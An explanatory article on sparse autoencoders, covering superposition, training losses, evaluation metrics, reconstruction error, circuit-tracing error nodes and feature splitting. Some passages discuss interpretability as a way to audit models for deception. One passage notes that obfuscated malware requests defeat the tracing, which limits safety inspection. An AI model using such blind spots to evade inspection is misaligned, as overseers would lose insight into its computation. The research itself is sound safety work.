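# Sparse autoencoder evaluations and the gap between learned features and model computation

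## What sparse autoencoders do and what they were expected to deliver

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can hold thousands or millions. SAEs are a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind SAEs to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning that goes back to the 1990s.

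SAEs became popular around 2023 because many of the learned directions seemed to match concepts people recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. This raised the hope that the learned directions were a list of the model's own concepts, and that someone could check a model for dangerous concepts by reading through the list.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Many layers also contain neurons, hidden units that each output one number per token. All of these numbers are called activations, and they have no labels to show what they represent.

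The obvious way to read activations, one neuron at a time, mostly fails for language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic. Such neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

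The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more variables than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks to compress a list of synthetic variables into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the variables were active most of the time, a network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. When the variables were usually zero, the network stored extra ones by using overlapping directions.

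In the simplest case, two variables share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers the first variable as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If only x₁ is on, with value 1, then h = 1 and the readout is (1, 0), which is correct. If both are on with value 1, then h = 0 and the readout is (0, 0), so both are lost. The readout fails only when both variables are active, so errors become less frequent as the variables become rarer. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, each interfering only slightly with the others.

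This reasoning assumes that networks represent variables as directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that what happens in toy networks also happens in real ones. Elhage and colleagues thought both were likely, but said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The hope of a complete list

Much of the interest in superposition came from safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. They thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. With a complete list of features, a person could make claims that begin with "every" or "no". Ordinary testing can't support such claims because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. They also expected a list to help with "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody knew to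 look for.

They expected even a safe model to have features for deception, since a model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel. The claim they had in mind was that none of these features takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. The list of features was therefore meant to be a first step, followed by an analysis of how they interact.

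They saw three ways to get such a list: build models without superposition, take an ordinary model and work out its directions afterwards, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues tried the first but gave it up because training can favour neurons that respond to more than one situation, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both, even though superposition is impossible when only one neuron fires at a time. Bricken and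 colleagues then turned to the second approach, using SAEs to find the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation vector x and tries to output the same vector. In between, it has to pass through a wide layer of hidden units, most of which must stay at zero. These hidden units are the latents. In its basic form the whole network is two equations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

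$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the activation vector and that latent's row of weights, then adds a bias. If the result is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and the latent is off. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has one direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and its width is the number of latents.

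Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared reconstruction error pushes the output towards the input. The second term penalizes latent activations, which pushes them towards zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tiny latents paired with very long decoder directions would avoid the penalty, so implementations either fix the directions at length one or multiply the penalty by their length. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

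A small example shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). All decoder biases are zero, λ is 0.1, and the input activation is (1.6, 1.2).

1. The encoder weights of the first latent are (1, −1.5), with no bias. The latent computes 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0.
2. The second latent has weights (−1, 1), also with no bias. It computes −1.6 + 1.2 = −0.4, so it is off too.
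3. The third latent has weights (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −0.05. It computes 1.28 + 0.72 − 0.05 = 1.95 and fires.
4. The decoder outputs 1.95 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.56, 1.17).
5. The reconstruction misses by (0.04, 0.03), for a squared error of 0.0025. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, and the loss is 0.1975.

The autoencoder could also reconstruct the same activation perfectly with the first latent at 1.6, the second at 1.2 and the third off. But the penalty would then be 0.28, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses a single latent.

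Suppose the language model built this vector from two separate variables, with values 1.6 and 1.2. The SAE would still represent them as one combined feature, because its loss measures only how short and accurate the description is, not how the model produced the vector or what later layers do with it.

Researchers have changed the sparsity rule several times, and four versions come up again and again:

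- ReLU SAEs use the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking the latents that stay on (1.95 in the example, where 2 would have been exact).
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, took to large scale, keep the k strongest latents on each token, zero the rest and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k strongest activations across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use many latents and another just one.
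- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, leave values above it unchanged and penalise L0 directly.

### Latents and features

Latents and features are easily confused, but the evaluations need to distinguish them. A latent is a hidden unit created by training an SAE, and anyone can look up when it fires and which direction it adds. A feature is a variable that the language model itself represents or uses. The evaluations test whether a given latent corresponds to a feature.

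Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the units a sparse autoencoder learns and the variables the model itself uses. Anthropic's researchers write of a dictionary with 34 million features, but that number is the width they chose before training the autoencoder, and it doesn't measure how many variables the model has.

The second notion is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and didn't fully commit to any of them, though they mostly had in mind a property of the input for which a sufficiently large model would have a dedicated neuron. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and stayed agnostic.

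### Why the early results were encouraging

The founding result came in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They used 8 billion recorded activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron had the same function. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a second transformer, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent.

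Bricken and colleagues said they picked that example because it was easy to analyse. They also had one author score 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, so the annotator usually could not even guess what a neuron represented. The sample was small and had a single judge, but the difference is very large.

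The causal evidence is more interesting because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them. If removing a latent harms only the predictions its description suggests, the latent has some connection to the model's behaviour and isn't purely a pattern in the text.

The worry then was that the method would not work on a model of realistic size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) addressed this worry with three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, sycophancy, power-seeking or security holes in code,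 and increasing their activation changed the model's output to match.

A safety inspector would want to find entries like these on the list. The researchers warned against reading too much into them, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with an SAE of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues had found ways to cut the share of dead latents to 7%. In its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI said it hoped interpretability would one day provide "strong assurances" about how models behave. It also estimated that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents, and neither company claimed at the time to have one.

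### How researchers score a dictionary

Nobody has an answer key for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect measurements. A few of them come up constantly.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations using labeled examples. To build one for French, a researcher collects French and non-French texts, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weight vector w and a bias b so that w·x + b is positive when the activation x comes from a French text. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about whether a text is French in a simple form. A probe doesn't require an SAE, but it detects only the concept the researcher chose to look for.

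A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only a few units, here SAE latents. The usual method picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits the classifier on those alone. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single latent tracks the concept closely. Gao and colleagues ran a version of this on 61 labelled tasks, trying every latent separately and keeping the best. They pointed out that the method's main weakness is that it assumes which concepts are natural for a model to have.

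Auto-interpretability scoring uses a language model in place of a human annotator. The model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in passages the judge has not seen. The score is the judge's accuracy or the correlation between its predictions and the latent's actual activations. This method scales to thousands of latents, but it can give vague descriptions high scores. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly under an earlier version of the method.

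The last tool compares directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example above, the third latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first. To compare a dictionary with a set of known directions, or with another dictionary, researchers find the closest partner for each entry and report the similarities.

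Researchers know the true directions only in artificial data they generated themselves, and papers differ in how they match latents to those directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) matches each true direction to its nearest latent, so several directions can be matched to the same latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) prevents this by matching them one-to-one.

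SAEBench, the standard test suite, includes several of these measurements among its eight metrics. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 200 SAEs.

| Metric | What the evaluator does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Puts reconstructions in place of the model's activations | How much of the model's predictive performance survives |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe latents and predict their firing | How well a written description fits a latent |
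| Sparse probing | Fits a classifier on 1, 2 or 5 latents | Whether a few latents track a labelled concept |
| RAVEL | Transfers latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris | Whether one fact (the country) changes while others (the language) stay put |
| Feature absorption | Looks for words where the main latents for a first letter fail and other latents fill in | How often a general latent has unexplained gaps |
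| Unlearning | Forces biology-related latents to negative values | Whether the model loses biology knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroes latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions | Whether a few latents contain the whole cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes the latents most relevant to one class | Whether that class's probe suffers and the others don't |

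The suite exists because most earlier work had judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on that measure do not reliably carry over to the suite's other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, score slightly worse on the traditional measures and much better on those that test whether separate concepts get separate latents.

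The newer metrics also have problems. Chanin found that SCR and TPP scores fell as SAEs trained, at least when the evaluator zeroed 500 latents. Taken literally, these scores rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. The most reliable metric in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5, but even it had difficulty distinguishing close variants of the same design. When the SAEs were similar, the metrics produced almost unrelated rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.08.

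Better benchmarks could fix the noise, but not the harder problem that reconstruction, sparsity and ease of description are properties of the SAE, while the hope in 2022 was to learn about the model. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that gives every possible activation vector its own latent. Such an SAE would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

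RAVEL and unlearning provide stronger evidence because they intervene on the model. But pushing activations along a direction can change a model's output even if the model does not use that direction as a variable. Templeton and colleagues conceded in their abstract that they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether their dictionary faithfully captured the model's computations. A test therefore has to establish whether a dictionary would score worse if its latents were not the model's features.

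## Reconstruction error and its cost to the model's predictions

If an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of an activation, examining the latents won't reveal that part, however well they are described. Researchers measure the missing part by its size and by how much worse the language model predicts text without it. The same SAE can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### Explained variance and the number of active latents

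Explained variance compares an SAE's errors with those of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄. Over a sample of tokens,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Some papers report only the fraction on the right, calling it "normalised mean squared error" or "fraction of variance unexplained". A value of 0.2 for that fraction means an explained variance of 0.8.

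An SAE can almost always explain more variance by using more latents on each token (a higher L0). In a space of d dimensions, d independent directions are enough to rebuild any vector exactly, so good reconstruction means little once L0 gets close to d. Researchers therefore plot explained variance against L0 and compare SAEs at the same L0. The best point on the curve depends on the purpose. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 in GPT-2 small made latents harder to describe by the word patterns that trigger them. It also made individual latents better at tracking labelled concepts up to a point, but they got worse at this at an L0 of 512.

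Explained variance also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the direction matters to the model. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and only the second determines whether the next word is "yes" or "no". An SAE that reproduces the first direction and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance but discards the information the model needs to choose between the two words.

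An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right directions. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs could explain most of the variance and still miss most of the directions used to generate the data. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in one small transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while dictionaries from separate runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs.

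### The floor under reconstruction

The obvious way to shrink the error is to train a larger SAE for longer. Gao and colleagues measured how far this goes on GPT-4, using activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Their results fit the curve

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where L is the normalised error and C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4.

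Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. If the curve held far beyond the tested range, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have an error of 0.09 + 0.056 = 0.146, leaving about 15% of the variance unexplained.

The first term is a constant that sets a floor on the error. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there should be a constant, but including one made the fit substantially better. They suggested that activations may contain other structure besides sparse directions, with pure noise as the extreme case. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor a little. In a second fit, it falls as k^(−0.085), where k is the number of active latents, so doubling k lowers it by about 6%. They also found that larger language models of the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

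The exact value of the constant, 0.09, is somewhat uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted curve rather than from observing an SAE stop improving. But even without any floor, an exponent of 0.084 would make a nearly complete reconstruction require an impractical amount of compute.

### Loss recovered

A missing 15% might be harmless if the model makes no use of it. To find out, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the later layers compute as usual. Then they look at the model's loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

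$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and L_deleted is its loss when those activations are set to zero.

Loss recovered can make reconstructions look better than they are because its zero point is the loss when the activations are deleted. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the reconstructions raise it to 2.4, and deleting the activations raises it to 12.0. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.4) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 96%, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third, from e^(−2.0) = 13.5% to e^(−2.4) = 9.1%.

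Deleting the whole residual stream at some layer removes the later layers' input, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A loss of 12.0 is worse than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of ln 50,000 = 10.8. A predictor that ignores the text and uses only token frequencies would score 50% on this scale if its loss were 7. The score also depends on how much the deletion raises the loss. If deleting the activations raised the loss only to 5.0, the SAE in the example would score 87% with exactly the same damage to the model's predictions.

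Gao and colleagues made this objection about their own results. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but they preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. Loss can be converted into compute this way because it falls smoothly as a language model's training compute grows. GPT-4's loss with the SAE matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

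So the same experiment gives 98.2% on one scale and 10% on the other. Loss changes slowly with compute, so I would not take the 10% to mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. If loss fell as C^(−0.05), for example, where C is compute, a tenfold increase in compute would lower it by only 11%. Still, the compute figure has a meaningful unit, and it describes the degradation from replacing activations at a single layer.

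The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is only loosely related to how much it harms the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the SAE's width, the model's loss rose smoothly with the reconstruction error. But TopK SAEs harmed the predictions less than other SAEs with the same reconstruction error, so the harm depends on the error's direction as well as its size.

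### Reconstructions compared with random errors

Loss also misses some of the damage, because it looks only at the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and with the SAE in place it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the loss is unchanged, although the model now prefers a different runner-up. The KL divergence compares the whole distributions P (before) and Q (after):

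$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and about 0.42 in this example.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee used this measure to test whether an SAE's errors are worse than random ones. For each reconstruction, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from the original activation, spliced each of the two into the model, and compared the results. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors "pathological". The result suggested that the distance SAEs are trained to reduce is a poor guide to how much an error changes the model's predictions.

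Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random points were too weak a baseline. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while a random step goes equally in all of them, so much of it falls in directions where real activations barely vary. For a more realistic step, they drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved the original activation along the difference between the two. Using two real activations gave nearly the same results.

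They repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. The reconstructions still harmed the model's predictions far more than uniformly random steps did, but about as much as realistic random steps. The match was close at layer 6, which they studied most, but varied considerably at other layers.

This explains most of the puzzle, but it also makes a complete list of the model's features seem less likely. The error disturbs the model about as much as a piece of realistic activation of the same length, whereas meaningless noise in unused directions should have had as little effect as the random steps.

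Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE latents and tested whether GPT-2 responded to them as it does to real ones. Real activations sit on plateaus, where a small perturbation barely changes the output. The artificial activations behaved more like real ones when the researchers matched the statistics and geometry of the latents, but they still lacked the plateaus. The researchers concluded that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents".

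### What the error contains

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, listed several possible reasons why models perform imperfectly on reconstructions. Researchers may still be bad at training SAEs. SAEs may need more active latents per token. Some of the signal may be dense, or present on most tokens, and so doesn't suit a sparse code. Or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong at some level, which better training would not fix.

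Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to tell such cases apart by checking how much of the error a linear function of the original activation can predict. A direction that the SAE has not learned leaves error that a linear function can predict. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has only one latent, with direction (1, 0). On the activation (1.6, 1.2) it outputs (1.6, 0), so the error is (0, 1.2). The error is always the second coordinate, so a linear function predicts it perfectly.

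Suppose the SAE does have a latent for the second direction, but the latent fires only above a threshold of 0.5. The error is then 0.4 when the coordinate is 0.4, and zero when the coordinate is 1.2. No linear function can fit that jump, so part of the error is nonlinear even though the SAE has the right direction in its dictionary.

Engels and colleagues ran the test on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open-weight models from Google and Meta. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted the linear function on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, a range they summarise as about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

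Shrinkage alone does not explain this result, although the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, at a fixed L0, wider SAEs had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. The nonlinear error shrank somewhat in other layers. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend in the middle layers continues, widening the dictionary will keep adding missing directions but leave a fixed amount of nonlinear error.

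Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of a 16,000-latent SAE's error to look for directions the original had not learned. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained on the nonlinear part and 54% on the linear part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and neither SAE found much, since both left more than half of the variance unexplained.

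Improving the encoder barely reduced the reconstruction error. When the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and used a search procedure to choose the latents for each activation, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear part stayed almost unchanged.

Both parts matter to the model's predictions, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But this doesn't show where the nonlinear error comes from. The original activation is the reconstruction plus the error, so adding the error back restores anything the SAE missed and also cancels any mistakes the SAE introduced, and either effect would improve the loss.

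### Error nodes in circuit analysis

The error becomes harder to ignore when researchers trace a computation through several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, does this with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder reads the input to a layer's block of neurons and predicts the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Both use a small number of active latents. In the paper's cross-layer version, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

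Ameisen and colleagues built what they call a replacement model by replacing every block of neurons with the transcoder's predictions and keeping the original's attention layers, which move information between tokens. They tested one with 10 million latents, built from an 18-layer research model. Its top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. To leave out trivial cases, they used only prompts where the original's top choice was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the match on ordinary text could well be higher. The 50% figure is for this small research model, not for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model in their companion paper.

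To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in. Suppose a block of neurons outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder predicts (2.6, 1.1). The researchers add the difference, (0.4, −0.1), at that point as a fixed quantity called an error node. With all the error nodes in place and the attention patterns fixed at their original values, the output matches the original model's exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it provides no evidence that the latents are right.

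The researchers then draw a graph of how the active latents, input tokens and error nodes affect one another and the output. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so influence that traces back to one can't be traced any further. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

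Error nodes sometimes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could see latents related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them. They point out that such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. This is a problem for safety inspections, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

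Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute the outputs by a different method from the original model. To test for this, the researchers made the same small changes inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries did no better on this test and in some respects did worse.

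In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million latents. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that if this method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method has a significant chance of missing the relevant computation.

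A project from AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, looked at what error nodes do in one simple task. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* describes experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". The researchers scored a partial model by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

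Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, M is the full model, C is the partial model, and ∅ is a model with every node set to its average value.

Faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, and its denominator caused the same problem. When the full model's prediction of the verb was uncertain, the denominator was close to zero and the scores became extreme. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when the researchers kept only the sentences on which the full model's prediction was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

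When the researchers then replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness dropped to 0.13. Restoring the original values of just 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to help compute latents that the SAEs capture in later layers.

The errors may contain features that the SAEs missed, or partial results that become a recognisable feature only after several layers have contributed. A commenter, citing results from Engels and colleagues, suggested instead that removing the errors may just give later layers unfamiliar inputs that they can't process properly. One of the researchers replied that swapping in the error nodes from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model toward the other verb form, which is hard to explain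 if the errors contain no information about the sentence. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they did not test the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately.

### Training on the model's output

If the goal is to preserve the model's predictions, one remedy is to train the SAE on them directly. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name end-to-end SAEs. Instead of matching the original activation, an end-to-end SAE has to keep the model's output close to the original output:

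$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P_{\text{SAE}}\big) + \lambda\,S(z)$$

P is the model's original prediction, P_SAE is its prediction with the reconstruction in place, and S(z) is a sparsity penalty on the latents. The SAE no longer has to use latents to represent parts of the activation that don't affect the output. At the same L0, end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs.

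In exchange, end-to-end SAEs give up close reconstruction of the activations. Because many different activations can lead to the same output, one of these SAEs may produce a vector that is far from the original but reaches the same prediction by a different path through the later layers. Its latents would then describe a computation that produces the prediction but may not be the one the model performs. For this reason, Braun and colleagues preferred a second version that also penalises differences in the activations of later layers.

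Lee and Heimersheim tested both ordinary and end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small, scaling each SAE's error to different lengths. For ordinary SAEs, the effect on the model's predictions grew much as it did for realistic random steps. For end-to-end SAEs, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations, and then rose sharply. End-to-end training apparently produced errors that, although large, have little effect on the predictions at their usual size.

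Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of individual latents, expecting the end-to-end ones to affect the output more strongly. At an L0 of about 30, latents from the basic end-to-end SAE had the weakest effects of the three types. Those from the second version had weaker effects than ordinary latents for short pushes and similar effects for longer ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the activation space, so more of them point where real activations vary little. They caution that comparing the types at equal L0 may be unfair, since an end-to-end SAE recovers more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

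## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

Widening a dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, but it also changes which latents the dictionary contains. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. This is a problem for the hope of a complete list of the model's features, because researchers choose the width. If every width produces a different list, it isn't clear which list, if any, contains the features the model itself uses.

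### One latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues saw this happen with base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents covered roughly the same text. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

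At least some of these distinctions matter for the model's predictions. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The latent for digits therefore promotes digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical text favoured continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine-learning text, favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

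Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would have one latent per cluster, and a larger one would give the features in a cluster their own latents. If so, splitting is harmless and the exact width matters little. But they noticed that families of related latents did not form a neat tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next. Merging is hard to explain if a larger dictionary only adds detail.

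### Why the training objective rewards splitting

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to show why latents merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six latents can assign one to each direction. A blue square, with both values at 1, then activates two latents, for a total activation of 2.

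A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination of color and shape. The latent for blue squares points halfway between "blue" and "square" and by itself reproduces the same vector, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the larger dictionary activates one latent instead of two, and its penalty is 29% smaller. The larger dictionary has no latent for blue, although the model still represents blue as a separate variable.

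Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a similar example in which a broad concept splits into its subtypes. Every text about cats activates a "pet" direction and a "cat" direction, and every text about dogs activates "pet" and "dog", always with value 1. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available for this family:

| Latents available | Directions they learn | Active per text | Squared error |
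|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and some dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0 |

A dictionary with one latent has a general latent that fires on every text about pets, but a dictionary with two does not. With three, the general latent can return, but in this example it would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity, since two latents already reconstruct everything with only one active at a time.

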